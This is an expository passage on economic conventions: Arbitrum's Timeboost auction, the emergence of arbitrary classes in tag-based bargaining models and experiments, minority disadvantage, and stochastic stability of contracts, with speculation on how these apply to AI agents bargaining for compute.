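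Arbitrum introduced a different version of this idea, called Timeboost, on 17 April 2025. Every minute, traders submit sealed bids to use an "express lane" for the next minute. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The winner's transactions go through immediately, while the sequencer delays everyone else's by 200 milliseconds. Arrival time still decides the order within each lane, but a trader can now buy a head start that few rivals could overcome with a faster connection.

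Some of the racing stopped after Arbitrum changed its rule. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) compared Arbitrum with similar networks that had not changed theirs. It tracked bursts of identical transactions, which traders send in the hope that one copy will arrive in time. After the change, these duplicates fell relative to the other networks, and Arbitrum's revenue rose. Traders without priority failed more often when they competed for the same opportunities.

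Messias and Torres (2025) are more critical of Timeboost in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*. In their data, which now run to April 2026, 13.83% of all transactions failed before Timeboost and 12.61% failed afterwards, but 30.49% of express-lane transactions failed. They conclude that the auction moved much of the waste into the express lane. This does not contradict Capponi and Zhu, who measured duplicates specifically and had other networks for comparison. A before-and-after count cannot separate the auction's effect from other changes on Arbitrum.

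Three bidders won 99.74% of the 494,608 auctions that Messias and Torres examined. Two of the three, the trading firms Wintermute and Selini Capital, together won 77%. Possession lasted only a minute and everyone could bid for the next minute, yet the group of holders hardly changed for most of the year. On average, winners used the lane in only about 11% of the blocks (batches of transactions) produced during their minute.

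Messias and Torres think both firms probably already had highly optimised connections. If so, the firms may have kept their lead when the rule changed to favour money instead of speed. But the figures on who controlled the lane begin with the auction, so they cannot show that the same firms led before it.

Messias and Torres estimate that Wintermute made 2,267 ether, Ethereum's currency, from express-lane trades and paid 1,079 for the lane, while Selini made about 2,648 and paid 1,009. By these figures, both winners kept more than half of their trading profit after paying for access, before any other costs. In *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution*, Mamageishvili, Schlegel and Taslimi (2026) found that the network received an even smaller share in early February 2026, when winning bids equaled 12.5% of express-lane profits, although their figure covers only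 profitable trades.

Competition then weakened on 12 February 2026, when Wintermute and Selini stopped bidding seriously against each other and began to get their access through Kairos, a service that wins the lane and resells it to many traders at once. Over the next six days, Kairos won 99.6% of the auctions. Arbitrum responded by raising the minimum bid from 0.001 to 0.0075 ether, and bidding almost ceased, with only 194 auctions attracting any bid in the following week. After Arbitrum restored the old minimum, all three usually bid again, but Wintermute and Selini mostly offered little more than the minimum. The price paid settled at 14.8% of the highest bid, down from 62.7% before the switch to Kairos, while the traders' estimated profits stayed about the same.

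Mamageishvili, Schlegel and Taslimi think weaker competition explains this better than more efficient use of the lane, since the same two traders remained dominant and total profits did not clearly rise. They do not claim the firms had an agreement. The two firms also paid Kairos outside the blockchain, so nobody can tell from public records how the three divided the savings. Still, an auction takes an advantage away from the firms that hold it only to the extent that others bid against them.

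Arbitrum now plans to abandon the express lane. Arbitrum's *Introduction to PGA (Priority Gas Auctions)*, as it stood in November 2026, explains that taking part in Timeboost requires special software and a forecast of profits for an entire minute, which keeps many traders out. If holders of Arbitrum's token approve the replacement, each transaction would carry its own bid, and the sequencer would sort transactions by bid every 125 milliseconds, using arrival time only to break ties. Transactions left waiting would move up the queue after each round at no extra charge, so even those that bid nothing would eventually get through. A winner would hold priority for only one transaction, though the traders with the most money could still win every time.

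## How arbitrary labels produce unequal classes

The firms that kept winning Arbitrum's auctions had money and fast connections. But one group can regularly get more than another without any such advantage, only because both groups expect it. Groups like these are classes in the sense used here. Agents tell them apart by a tag, a visible label such as a colour that has no bearing on ability or payoffs.

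### Bargaining from memory

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated how classes can form among agents that start out equal. Their agents bargain in pairs over a resource. Suppose it is 100 hours of computing time. Each agent demands 30, 50 or 70 hours without knowing what the other will demand. If the two demands add up to 100 or less, both agents get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. An agent therefore earns the following:

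| | The other demands 30 | The other demands 50 | The other demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It demands 30** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **It demands 50** | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **It demands 70** | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Neither side has a reason to change its demand if both ask for 50 hours, or if one asks for 70 and the other for 30. Both outcomes use all the hours and differ only in how they divide them. Equal sharing is an equilibrium in this game, unlike in the hawk-dove game, where an agent gains by fighting an opponent that yields. A population that ends up with unequal shares therefore had a stable equal alternative.

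Each agent remembers what its last m opponents demanded and assumes that the next one will demand 30, 50 or 70 with the same frequencies. Let p30 and p70 be the shares of remembered opponents that demanded 30 and 70. Demanding 30 always earns 30, while the agent expects to earn 50 × (1 − p70) on average by demanding 50 and 70 × p30 by demanding 70. An agent that remembers two demands of 30, six of 50 and two of 70 expects 30 from demanding 30, 40 from demanding 50 and 14 from demanding 70, so it demands 50. With a small probability ε, an agent ignores its memory and picks one of the three demands at random. Agents meet at random, and each bargains once per period on average.

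Axtell and colleagues first ran the model without tags. In one run with 100 agents, m = 10 and ε = 0.2, most agents were demanding 50 after 80 periods. In another run, from a different starting point, agents were demanding either 70 or 30 after 150 periods and hardly any demanded 50, which Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state. Two agents that both demanded 70 got nothing, and two that both demanded 30 left 40 hours unused, so the average agent got only about a quarter of the resource, half of an equal share. There were no classes, though, because the same agent would demand 70 at some times and 30 at others.

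The fractious state lasts because an agent that has never seen a demand of 50 never does best by making one. It would get 50 only from opponents that demand 30, and it could get 70 from them by demanding 70. Only random choices can bring demands of 50 into agents' memories, and an agent must see several close together before it changes its own behaviour. An agent with a longer memory must see more of them, so the average wait for equal sharing grows exponentially with m. With ten agents and ε = 0.1, the wait was over 100,000 periods when m was 13 and about a million when m was 18. It also grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the fractious state in the larger population lasted more than a billion periods.

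Axtell and colleagues point out that no human society could have a million interactions per person. Software agents that bargained once a second could complete a million periods in less than 12 days, although a billion would still take about 32 years.

### Adding a tag

Axtell and colleagues then gave 50 agents a dark tag and 50 a light one. The two types were otherwise identical. Each agent kept separate memories of dark and light opponents and used the one that matched its current opponent's tag. With m = 20 and ε = 0.2, four runs from different starting points led to four different societies:

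| Periods elapsed | Between dark and light | Among dark agents | Among light agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Equal sharing | Equal sharing | Equal sharing |
| 150 | Equal sharing | Close to equal sharing | Fractious |
| 225 | Dark agents get 70, light agents 30 | Equal sharing | Equal sharing |
| 260 | Dark agents demand 70, light agents 30 | Equal sharing | Fractious |

After 225 periods in the third run, the tag determined who got more. A light agent that demanded 50 from a dark one would usually get nothing, and a dark agent that demanded only 50 would needlessly give up 20 hours. In the fourth run the light agents were even worse off, because they also failed to share among themselves. Axtell and colleagues describe this as a divided underclass dominated by a united elite. This division can arise even though every agent, apart from occasional random demands, chooses the best response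 to what it remembers.

### Why classes rarely dissolve

Axtell and colleagues could not measure how long classes last because changes from a class system to equal sharing were too rare to study systematically, even with ten agents of each type, m = 10 and ε = 0.1. Populations without tags sometimes left the fractious state after only about a thousand periods.

The payoffs may explain why the two cases differ. When dark agents are getting 70 and light agents 30, a dark agent will switch to demanding 50 from light agents if three of its last ten light opponents demanded 50 and the other seven demanded 30, because demanding 70 would then earn it 49 on average and demanding 50 would earn it 50. When ε is 0.1, light agents demand 50 at random one time in 30, so a given dark agent has seen at least three such demands among its last ten about one time in 270.

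But a single dark agent that switches has little effect. A light agent will start demanding 50 only if at least seven of its last ten dark opponents demanded less than 70, and random choices alone would produce that about once in 1.7 million times. Only a tenth of a light agent's games against dark agents are with the one that switched. Light agents therefore keep demanding 30 from it, its memory fills with 30s again, and it goes back to demanding 70.

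Equal sharing spreads more easily in a fractious group without tags. An agent may switch to demanding 50 after seeing three or four such demands, and its own demands then help to convert others.

In the very long run, equal sharing within and between the types is stochastically stable if agents have long memories and the population is much larger than the memory length. But we can infer little from this about a particular group of agents if their operators replace them long before the classes dissolve.

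### How easily classes form

The runs with tags show that classes can form, but not how often. Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues (2011) rebuilt the simulation to find out, in *New insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*. With the original 100 agents and a memory length of m = 20, classes never emerged. They contacted Axtell to check that they had used the same decision rule. When they reduced the population to 20 and the memory length to 5, classes did emerge, but only rarely.

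Classes became much more common when Poza and colleagues gave agents a simpler learning rule, under which each agent responded only to the most common demand it remembered. This rule makes compromise less likely. Suppose an agent remembers four demands of 30, three of 50 and three of 70. Under the original rule it would demand 50, which earns 35 on average. Under the new rule it treats the next opponent as certain to demand 30, so it demands 70.

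In *Lattice Dynamics of Inequity*, Weisbuch (2018) describes agents that remember what each demand has earned them instead of what their opponents did. One tagged group came to dominate the other only if the agents' initial preferences already leaned that way. He therefore writes of the persistence of discrimination rather than the emergence of classes that Axtell and colleagues described. In his simulations on a grid, agents settled into fixed habits. Those getting 70 were the least likely to try anything else, with a chance of about one in a million, compared with about two in a thousand for those getting 30.

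Inequality arises more readily in some other versions. In *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2019), agents produced something together before dividing it. In most of the paper's models, one group usually ended up with more than its share of the work justified. Letting agents base their demands on how hard their partners had worked did little to prevent this. Together, the simulations support the claim that classes persist better than any claim about how often they form.

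### Red and blue players in Sydney

Classes form among people too. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, recruited 640 people, mostly students at the University of Sydney, to play a hawk-dove game for money. If both players fought, each lost 2 Australian dollars. If only one fought, that player won 2 and the other got nothing. If both yielded, each got 1. In most sessions, participants drew red or blue cards from a shuffled pack and kept their colour throughout. They met both colours equally often, and after each round the screen showed how often reds and blues had fought.

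In 15 of the 16 sessions that began with this game, players of one colour came to fight the other colour much more often than the other colour fought them. The pattern took an average of about 16 rounds to settle. It favoured blue in nine sessions and red in six. The advantaged players earned an average of 37 cents a round, and the disadvantaged players earned 21.

Random colours had much less effect in the Rome experiment by Fabbri and colleagues than in Sydney. In Rome, the computer reassigned colours before each contest, whereas players in Sydney kept theirs and could watch each colour's record build up. Either difference could explain the weaker effect. Unequal outcomes may not require visible colours if people always face members of a separate group. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, found that players matched within a single population mixed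 fighting and yielding. When the same players faced opponents from a second population, they moved towards a very unequal equilibrium.

After 32 rounds, Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis added a third option, cooperation. Two players who both cooperated got 3 each, but a player who cooperated against a fighter lost 1 while the fighter won 4. A purely selfish player would therefore never cooperate. Yet in the last 11 rounds, where a class system had formed, disadvantaged players cooperated in 90% of their meetings with each other. Advantaged players cooperated in only 4% of their meetings with each other and fought in 51%.

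This reverses the simulation, where the elite was united and the underclass divided. It also nearly closed the earnings gap. In the second game, advantaged players averaged 77 cents a round and disadvantaged players 70.5. The class system still survived. In 81% of meetings between the colours, one player fought and the other yielded. A disadvantaged group can do fairly well under an unequal convention if its members have something valuable to offer each other.

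Eight other sessions included the cooperative option from the start, and a class system formed in only one of them. When the researchers removed the option, a class system formed in four of the eight. This suggests that an attractive way to share prevents classes much more effectively than it dissolves them.

### Why small groups adapt first

In Sydney the two colours had equal numbers, so neither had a built-in advantage. But Bruner showed in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* that a minority can end up with less just because it is small, even if nobody is prejudiced and the groups are equally able. He called this the cultural Red King effect, after a finding in biology that a species can sometimes benefit from evolving more slowly than its partner.

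The effect comes from a difference in how often members of each group meet the other group. Suppose 10 new agents join 90 established ones and all 100 meet at random. A newcomer faces an established agent in 91% of its bargains, while an established agent faces a newcomer in only 10%. If every agent remembers ten opponents of the other type, a newcomer fills that memory in about 11 bargains and an established agent in about 99. The newcomers therefore adapt to the established agents long before the established agents have learned much about them.

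Whether fast learning hurts depends on the payoffs. Against opponents that choose at random, demanding 30 earns 30 on average, demanding 50 earns 33.3, and demanding 70 earns 23.3. Fast learners therefore have more reason to demand 30 than 70, and the slower group learns to exploit this. Equal sharing is also common because demanding 50 earns the most. If the unequal demands are 20 and 80 instead, demanding 20 earns 20 and demanding 80 earns 26.7, so fast learners have more reason to make the high demand than the low one.

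*The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor 2017) reports the same reversal in a version of Axtell and colleagues' model. The smaller group tended to lose when the low demand was 30 or more and had a slight advantage when it was 10 or 20.

The minority did much worse when agents were hostile early on. In populations of 18 majority agents and 2 minority agents, with possible demands of 30, 50 and 70, the majority got the larger share in about 20% of runs when agents began with random demands. This rose to about 85% as O'Connor made agents more likely to demand 70 the first time they met the other group. The minority's disadvantage also grew when some agents started out expecting the majority to get more, and these expectations removed the minority's advantage in games where it would otherwise have had one.

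*On the emergence of minority disadvantage* reports a test of the prediction with 112 people in 14 trials. Members of minority groups ended up with less. The effect could therefore disadvantage latecomers that arrive in small numbers and meet established agents with high expectations.

Among software agents, however, a developer could release enough copies to make the newcomers the majority within a day. The developer could also change how fast its agents learn. O'Connor notes that differences in institutional memory can have the same effect as differences in group size. An agent that draws on thousands of past bargains will barely respond to the next ten, so its opponents may have to adapt to it. She compares the advantage of slow learning to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out the window, leaving the other to swerve.

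### When agents can avoid the strong

A tag doesn't make an agent stronger, but some early agents might also be stronger than latecomers. In *Avoiding the bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) studied differences in strength by ranking 20 simulated agents from strongest to weakest. If two agents fought, the stronger got a payoff f, which the researchers varied between 0 and 1, and the weaker got nothing. An agent that yielded to a fighter got 0.4.

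When agents met at random and f was below 0.4, the whole population settled on either first possession or the mirror convention. Once f reached 0.4, the strongest agent had no reason to yield and always fought. At about 0.7, the convention collapsed, and the population split into a top half that always fought and a bottom half that always yielded.

The outcome changed when agents could choose whom to visit. They learned to avoid agents that always fought, and most of the population kept following a convention even when strength mattered a lot. At most about a fifth of the agents fought every time. However, as in the 2018 simulation by Foley, Forber and colleagues, the surviving convention was the mirror one, which does not protect holders. Weaker agents earned more than stronger ones because they received more visitors.

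In a further version, rank depended on past earnings. An agent that reached the top became aggressive, lost its visitors and fell back down the ranking. Over time, this evened out earnings completely, but the cycle became extremely long when agents changed partners slowly.

Avoidance works in this model because agents earn their payoffs by dealing with each other and can always find someone else to visit. Buyers might be able to avoid an overbearing AI seller in the same way, but an agent that needs the only available cluster can't avoid whoever holds it.

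### What could serve as a tag among AI agents

In the original tag model, chance determines which group is favoured. The model therefore shows that an arbitrary advantage can last, but not that the first to arrive will get it. Early movers would benefit only if the tag were linked to the order of arrival.

Early possession could turn an arbitrary label, such as an agent's developer, into a lasting disadvantage. Suppose developer A's agents book all the hours on a cluster before developer B's arrive. Under first possession, B's agents learn to yield to A's. The operator then cancels all bookings and has the agents bargain over the hours, so no agent is an incumbent. If the agents still remember opponents by developer, B's agents may keep yielding to A's.

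The payoffs in Axtell and colleagues' model show how lopsided these memories would have to be. A B agent does best to demand 30 if half of the A agents it remembers demanded 70 and the rest demanded 50. If all the B agents an A agent remembers demanded either 30 or 50, it does best to demand 70 only when at least eight of the last ten demanded 30. A small early lead might therefore fade, while a nearly complete one could turn into a class system that outlasts both the bookings and the first-possession rule. This fits Weisbuch's finding that inequality requires a biased start.

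A developer's name could serve as the tag if agents had to show who made them. It would be an imperfect example of an arbitrary label, because one developer's agents may be more capable than another's, which would give opponents a reason to yield apart from convention. The name of a model family could be especially durable, because a new version might inherit the expectations other agents formed about its predecessors. The class could then persist after all the agents that helped create it had been replaced.

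Release date is the tag most closely tied to arrival, but its effect would depend on whether agents used a fixed cutoff or a model's age. A convention that favoured models released before 2026 would always favour the same ones, while one that favoured models more than a year old would eventually favour today's latecomers too, as they aged.

Software agents can also change their labels more easily than people can change their skin colour. If a light agent could pass as dark in the third run above, it would get 70 from light agents and 50 from dark ones. As more agents did this, opponents could predict less from the label. A cluster operator that verified every agent's identity for security reasons would prevent this imitation, and might unintentionally make classes more durable.

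The agents in the original model remember only what opponents with each tag demanded, and have no concept of class. Dessalles, Galam and Phan (2006), in *Emergence in multi-agent systems, part II*, gave agents an explicit representation of the dominant class once it had emerged, and found that class behaviour could then become stochastically stable. A language-model agent could store this kind of representation in its notes as a sentence like "agents from this developer never back down", and share it with agents that have never bargained.

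## Which conventions survive in the long run

A class system can outlast the agents that created it, but no convention is completely secure. Agents sometimes depart from their best response by mistake, as an experiment or in protest. If enough of them do so at about the same time, the others have a reason to follow, and the population may switch to a different convention. The number of deviations needed to dislodge a convention varies, and in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), Peyton Young showed how to use these numbers to work out which conventions a population will follow most of the time.

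### Counting deviations

Suppose incumbents hold the slots on a cluster and latecomers have paying jobs to run, so the two groups need each other. They meet in pairs, one from each group, and each proposes one of two contracts. The unequal contract, U, gives most of the proceeds to the incumbent, and the equal contract, E, splits them evenly. If the proposals differ, the job doesn't run and neither side earns anything.

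| | Latecomer gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Both propose U** | 2 | 7 |
| **Both propose E** | 4 | 4 |
| **The proposals differ** | 0 | 0 |

Economists call this a contract game. The bus-seating example of Hwang and colleagues has the same structure.

Suppose everyone proposes U, and then a share q of the incumbents deviate to E. A latecomer now earns 2(1 − q) on average by proposing U and 4q by proposing E, so it switches once q is above 1/3. The population can also leave U if latecomers deviate. When a share p of them propose E, an incumbent earns 7(1 − p) from U and 4p from E, so it switches once p is above 7/11. The same reasoning gives the two ways out of E:

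| | If only incumbents deviate | If only latecomers deviate |
|---|---|---|
| **Share needed to leave U** | 1/3 (33%) | 7/11 (64%) |
| **Share needed to leave E** | 2/3 (67%) | 4/11 (36%) |

With 100 agents in each group, the easiest way out of U requires 34 incumbents to deviate, and the easiest way out of E requires 37 latecomers to deviate. E is harder to leave, so it is stochastically stable. If deviations are rare enough, the population will follow E almost all the time.

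If each of 100 agents had a 10% chance of deviating in any period, at least 34 would deviate in the same period about once in 14 billion periods, and at least 37 about once in 1.8 trillion. The three extra deviations make the event about 130 times rarer, and this ratio grows without limit as deviations become less common.

These waiting times also limit what we can learn from the result, because a population that starts at U could stay there for billions of periods even though U is not stochastically stable.

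When there are only two contracts and the groups are the same size, the stochastically stable contract is the one with the larger product of the two sides' payoffs. U gives 2 × 7 = 14 and E gives 4 × 4 = 16, so E is stochastically stable, even though U produces more in total. If U gave the incumbents 9 instead of 7, its product would be 18 and it would be the stable one.

### The contract theorem

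When there are three or more conventions, the path from one to another that takes the fewest deviations by agents may pass through a third, so comparing conventions in pairs is not enough. Young's method takes each convention in turn and finds the set of shifts that leads to it from all the others with the fewest deviations in total. The convention with the lowest total is stochastically stable.

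In *Social Coordination and Social Change*, Young (1996) compares three conventions for property in marriage, in which the man owns everything, the woman does, or they own it jointly. A sole owner gets 5 and the other spouse 1, while joint owners get 3 each. Moving from one kind of sole ownership to the other takes deviations by 1/6 of one group, moving from sole to joint ownership takes 1/4, and leaving joint ownership takes 3/8. The smallest total that links both other conventions to joint ownership is 1/6 + 1/4, or about 0.42. For either kind of sole ownership, the smallest total is 3/8 + 1/6, or about 0.54, so joint ownership is stochastically stable.

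Joint ownership would remain stable even if managing the property together reduced output, as long as each spouse still got more than √5, or about 2.24. At that threshold the couple would share about 4.5, compared with 6 under sole ownership, so equality can survive even when it considerably lowers total output.

*Conventional Contracts* (Young, 1998) found that this process tends to select efficient contracts that give each side a substantial fraction of the most it could get under any contract. When the possible contracts form a continuous range, the process selects the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, where that fraction is the same for both sides.

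For example, suppose latecomers can get any amount t from 0 to 10, and incumbents then get 20 − t²/5. Latecomers can get at most 10 and incumbents at most 20. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives latecomers 6.2 and incumbents 12.4, or 62% of each group's maximum.

When agents deviate at random, some propose the contract that is best for the other side. A group that gets only a small fraction of its maximum will switch after seeing few such proposals. If incumbents and latecomers each get 62% of their maximum, 38% of either group must make such proposals before the other group switches. Any other contract would leave one group with less than 62%, so fewer proposals would be enough to make that group switch.

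### When agents deviate for a reason

In the first table of deviations, the easiest way out of U is for incumbents to propose a contract that gives them less, and the easiest way out of E is for latecomers to do the same. Oddly, each group undermines the convention it prefers. This could happen by accident, but black passengers challenged segregation on buses by deliberately refusing to give up their seats. The challenge didn't come from mistakes by white passengers.

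Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, assumed that agents deviate only towards contracts that would give them a higher payoff if everyone adopted them. Under this assumption, the population leaves U if at least 7/11 of the latecomers deviate, and leaves E if at least 2/3 of the incumbents do. With 100 agents in each group, leaving U takes 64 deviations and leaving E takes 67, so E is still stochastically stable.

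The result changes once latecomers outnumber incumbents by about 5%. If there are 120 latecomers and 100 incumbents, leaving U takes 77 deviations and leaving E still takes 67. U is now stochastically stable, although the payoffs are the same as before. The larger group loses because a given share of it is less likely to deviate at the same time. (Hwang and colleagues point out that this differs from the familiar argument that members of large groups leave the effort to others.)

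Being few helps latecomers if they deviate for a reason but hurts them if they deviate at random. When deviations are random and there are 10% fewer latecomers than incumbents, the latecomers' accidental proposals of U become the easiest way for the population to change conventions, and U is stochastically stable. Neither effect depends on how quickly small groups learn, which caused the minority disadvantage in O'Connor's simulations.

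Most real populations probably lie in between. Hwang and colleagues represent this with a number ι. If agents deviate towards their own group's favoured contract with probability ε, they deviate away from it with probability ε to the power ι. When ι = 1, the two are equally likely. In the example with 120 latecomers, U is stochastically stable only if ι is above 2. If agents deviated towards their favoured contract 1% of the time, they would have to deviate away from it less than 0.01% of the time for U to be stochastically stable.

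Hwang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and Neary in which players deviated 20.85% of the time when their best response was the action they liked less, and 2.25% of the time when it was the one they preferred. These rates correspond to an ι of about 2.4. The comparison with the threshold of 2 is rough, because the threshold strictly applies only as the deviation rate approaches zero, and deviations were far from rare in the experiment.

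Deviating less often has the same effect on long-run stability as being a larger group. If latecomers asked for E 0.1% of the time while incumbents asked for U 1% of the time, the effect would be the same as making the latecomers 50% more numerous. Developers who train agents to follow established practice could therefore make an unequal practice harder to replace. Releasing more copies of a disadvantaged agent would not help replace it either, as long as each copy deviated independently.

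Hwang and colleagues use the model to interpret the end of serfdom in England. Between 1350 and 1450, cash rents replaced inherited labour obligations, although no law abolished serfdom. The Black Death had reduced the population by up to half in some areas, so fewer peasants had to refuse their obligations before lords were better off offering new terms. Records from Holywell-cum-Needingworth contain 191 individual refusals to perform labour services between 1353 and 1403, compared with 21 between 1288 and 1339.

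The plague also made labour scarce, which strengthened the peasants' position however many of them had to act together. Hwang and colleagues reply that most of the change came a generation later, when real wages were falling. This makes scarcity less convincing as the sole explanation, but it does not show that group size explains the rest.

### When costly deviations are rarer

So far we have assumed that an agent is equally likely to deviate whether it would lose a little payoff or a lot. Under the logit choice rule, the chance of a deviation falls exponentially with the payoff the agent loses by making it. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018) explain in *Positive feedback in coordination games* that we then have to add up these losses instead of just counting deviations.

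This makes E much more secure. When everyone else follows U, a latecomer that asks for E gives up only 2, because it gets little from U to begin with. When everyone else follows E, an incumbent that asks for U gives up 4. If agents deviate only in their own favour and the size of each group is set to 1, the total loss needed to leave U is 7/11 × 2 = 1.27, and the total loss needed to leave E is 2/3 × 4 = 2.67. Latecomers would therefore have to outnumber incumbents by more than two to one, instead of by 5%, before U became stochastically stable.

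Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, compared four assumptions about deviations. Each leads to a different division when the two groups are the same size and can choose from a fine range of contracts. Applied to the contracts that pay latecomers t and incumbents 20 − t²/5, their results give the following:

| How agents deviate | Solution selected | Latecomers get | Incumbents get |
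|---|---|---|---|
| In any direction, all deviations equally likely | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Only in their own favour, all such deviations equally likely | Nash | 5.8 | 13.3 |
| In any direction, costly deviations rarer | Logit | 6.6 | 11.2 |
| Only in their own favour, costly deviations rarer | Egalitarian | 7.8 | 7.8 |

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two groups' payoffs. It arises when agents deviate in their own favour, because the most effective demand is for slightly more than the current contract gives. The other side gives in most easily when it would lose only a small percentage of its payoff. When latecomers get 5.8 and early movers get 13.3, taking 0.1 from the latecomers lowers their payoff by about 1.7%, and giving them 0.1 more lowers the early movers' payoff by about the same percentage, so neither group can win a concession more easily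 than the other.

When deviations with larger losses are also rarer, those losses determine which convention survives. About half of either group must still deviate to overturn a convention, but members of the poorer group have less to lose by deviating. A convention is therefore hardest to overturn when the poorer group gets as much as possible, which along this range of contracts means equal payoffs. The total payoff is then 15.6, compared with 19.1 under the Nash solution.

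Conventions do not necessarily become more equal when agents deviate intentionally rather than at random. In this example, intentional deviation reduces the latecomers' payoff from 6.2 to 5.8 when all deviations in an agent's own favour are equally likely. The difference is much larger in an example by Naidu and colleagues with only three contracts. Random deviations select a contract that gives the two groups payoffs of 12 and 20, while deviations in the agents' own favour select one that gives them 5 and 60.

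To see how people deviate, Hwang, Lim and colleagues had 100 participants in Hong Kong play a contract game with five contracts. In each session, two groups of ten played for 200 rounds. Participants knew what each contract would pay them but not what it would pay the other group, so they could not simply apply a familiar idea of fairness.

More than 90% of choices were best responses. Of the 1,012 that were not, 844 asked for at least as much as the best response would have given, which fits the assumption that people deviate in their own favour. Chance would account for some of this, because participants in poor positions had more contracts above their current one than below it. But in one such position, 94% of deviations were upward, compared with the 75% expected from random choices. People also deviated more often when their best response paid little.

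Both patterns point to the egalitarian solution in the long run, but only one of the five sessions ended there. Three settled on the Nash contract and one on the Kalai-Smorodinsky contract. These results are consistent with the theory, since 200 rounds are far too few to show which convention lasts longest. Participants in three pilot sessions could see everyone's payoffs, and all three sessions reached the egalitarian contract within a few rounds. The participants may well have brought that norm from outside the laboratory.

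### Why local interaction speeds up change

If every agent deals with every other, a new convention can replace the old one only when a fixed share of a whole group deviates at about the same time. As the population grows, the number of deviations needed rises and the expected wait grows exponentially. If agents deal only with a few neighbours, a handful of deviations can establish a new convention locally, which can then spread.

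Hwang, Naidu and Bowles illustrate this with agents arranged in a ring. Suppose there are 100 incumbents, with four latecomers between each neighbouring pair. Each latecomer deals only with the two incumbents it sits between, so each incumbent deals with eight latecomers. Everyone currently follows E, and agents deviate 1% of the time, always in their own group's favour.

If two neighbouring incumbents both propose U, the four latecomers between them have nobody else to deal with, so their best response is to propose U too. Each of the two incumbents then faces four latecomers that propose U and four that propose E. It earns 28 by proposing U and 16 by proposing E, so it keeps proposing U. The new convention sustains itself in this part of the ring, and it can spread to the next four latecomers whenever the next incumbent switches to U and they follow.

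When agents deal only with their neighbours, a convention can be replaced through a series of small joint deviations, and some pair of neighbours will deviate together about once in every 100 periods. If the same agents all dealt with each other, 67 of the 100 incumbents would have to deviate together to replace it, which would happen less than once in 10^100 periods.

It speeds up change toward U more than change toward E. A pocket of E can start in a ring that follows U only if six of the eight latecomers around some incumbent deviate together, which happens about once in 360 million periods. The pocket then needs two more latecomers to deviate together each time it expands, whereas a pocket of U needs only one incumbent to deviate. The unequal convention is stochastically stable here too.

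While a new convention spreads, different places follow different rules. In *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, Young and Burke (2000) studied how Illinois farmers and landowners share crops. They describe areas where almost everyone uses the same terms, with abrupt changes at the boundaries. They argue that a customary contract lasts because it shapes what people expect and consider fair.

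Desegregation in the American South produced a similar patchwork. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles report that lunch counters in more than 100 cities desegregated within a year of the first sit-in, before federal law required it. Some towns then had desegregated hotels and segregated motels, while others had the reverse. Local tipping would produce this pattern, although civic leaders negotiated some of the changes, so not all of them came from separate individual decisions.

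A convention's survival also depends on how much information each group has. An incumbent that remembers its last five latecomers will switch from U to E after four of them ask for E. One that remembers fifty will switch only after 32 ask, so a short burst of protest has less effect on it. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles suggest that elites often have more information because they share it widely, while poorer groups know mainly what happens nearby. In the 2024 version of their paper, they apply the model to wages and find that an unequal wage convention can withstand workers' uncoordinated refusals.

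### When agents follow different rules

Agents from different developers may learn or deviate differently. *Building Stable Conventions* (Newton, 2018) proves that one of two conventions is stochastically stable if every agent's rule leans towards it, in a precise sense defined in the paper. This holds for any network and any mixture of such rules, including when some agents decide in groups. The result does not settle whether U or E is stable, because incumbents lean towards U and latecomers towards E.

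A population can also remain divided when everyone prefers the same outcome. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, consider a game in which two agents get 4 each if both choose A and 2 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one choosing A gets 0 and the other gets 3. In their example, 30% of agents seek risk and choose A, 70% avoid risk and choose B, and neither group has a reason to switch. The average payoff is 1.97, compared with 2 if everyone chose B and 4 if everyone chose A.

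Mohammadi and colleagues show that a split like this can be the only stochastically stable outcome. A designer could end the split by making enough agents sufficiently more willing to take risks, but changing a few agents drastically or many agents slightly would not work.

### What the contract game leaves out

In the contract game, both sides get nothing if they fail to agree, but in a contest over possession the incumbent still has the resource. Suppose it can earn 2 by running its own jobs in the slot while it waits for a latecomer to accept its terms. It then gains only 5 by agreeing on U and 2 by agreeing on E, while a latecomer still gains 2 from U and 4 from E.

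This reverses the result for equal groups with random deviations. Leaving U still requires 1/3 of the incumbents to deviate, but leaving E now requires only 2/7 (29%) of the latecomers to do so. An incumbent loses less when an equal agreement fails, so fewer latecomers need to propose U before incumbents switch to it. U is also stochastically stable if agents deviate only in their own favour, since leaving it now takes deviations by 5/7 of the latecomers, while leaving E still takes deviations by 2/3 of the incumbents. Possession can therefore stabilise an unequal convention even when there are no more latecomers than incumbents.

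The contract game also leaves out losses from fighting. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles acknowledge that violence or government sanctions could make disagreement more harmful to one side than the other, but they set this possibility aside. In the hawk-dove game with V = 4 and C = 10, overthrowing first possession takes deviations by just over 40% of latecomers, and overthrowing the mirror convention takes deviations by the same share of incumbents. Counting deviations therefore gives no reason to expect one convention over the other, unless something else differs, such as the number of rivals in Wood's model.

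If the loser of a fight loses 100 instead of 10, incumbents will yield once 4% of latecomers fight, rather than 40%. More damaging fights therefore make first possession easier to overthrow if every deviation is equally likely. But a latecomer that challenges an incumbent now expects to lose 48 instead of 3. If agents are less likely to make deviations that lose them more, as the logit rule assumes, first possession becomes more secure, because the total loss needed to overthrow it rises from 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to 0.04 × 48 = 1.92.

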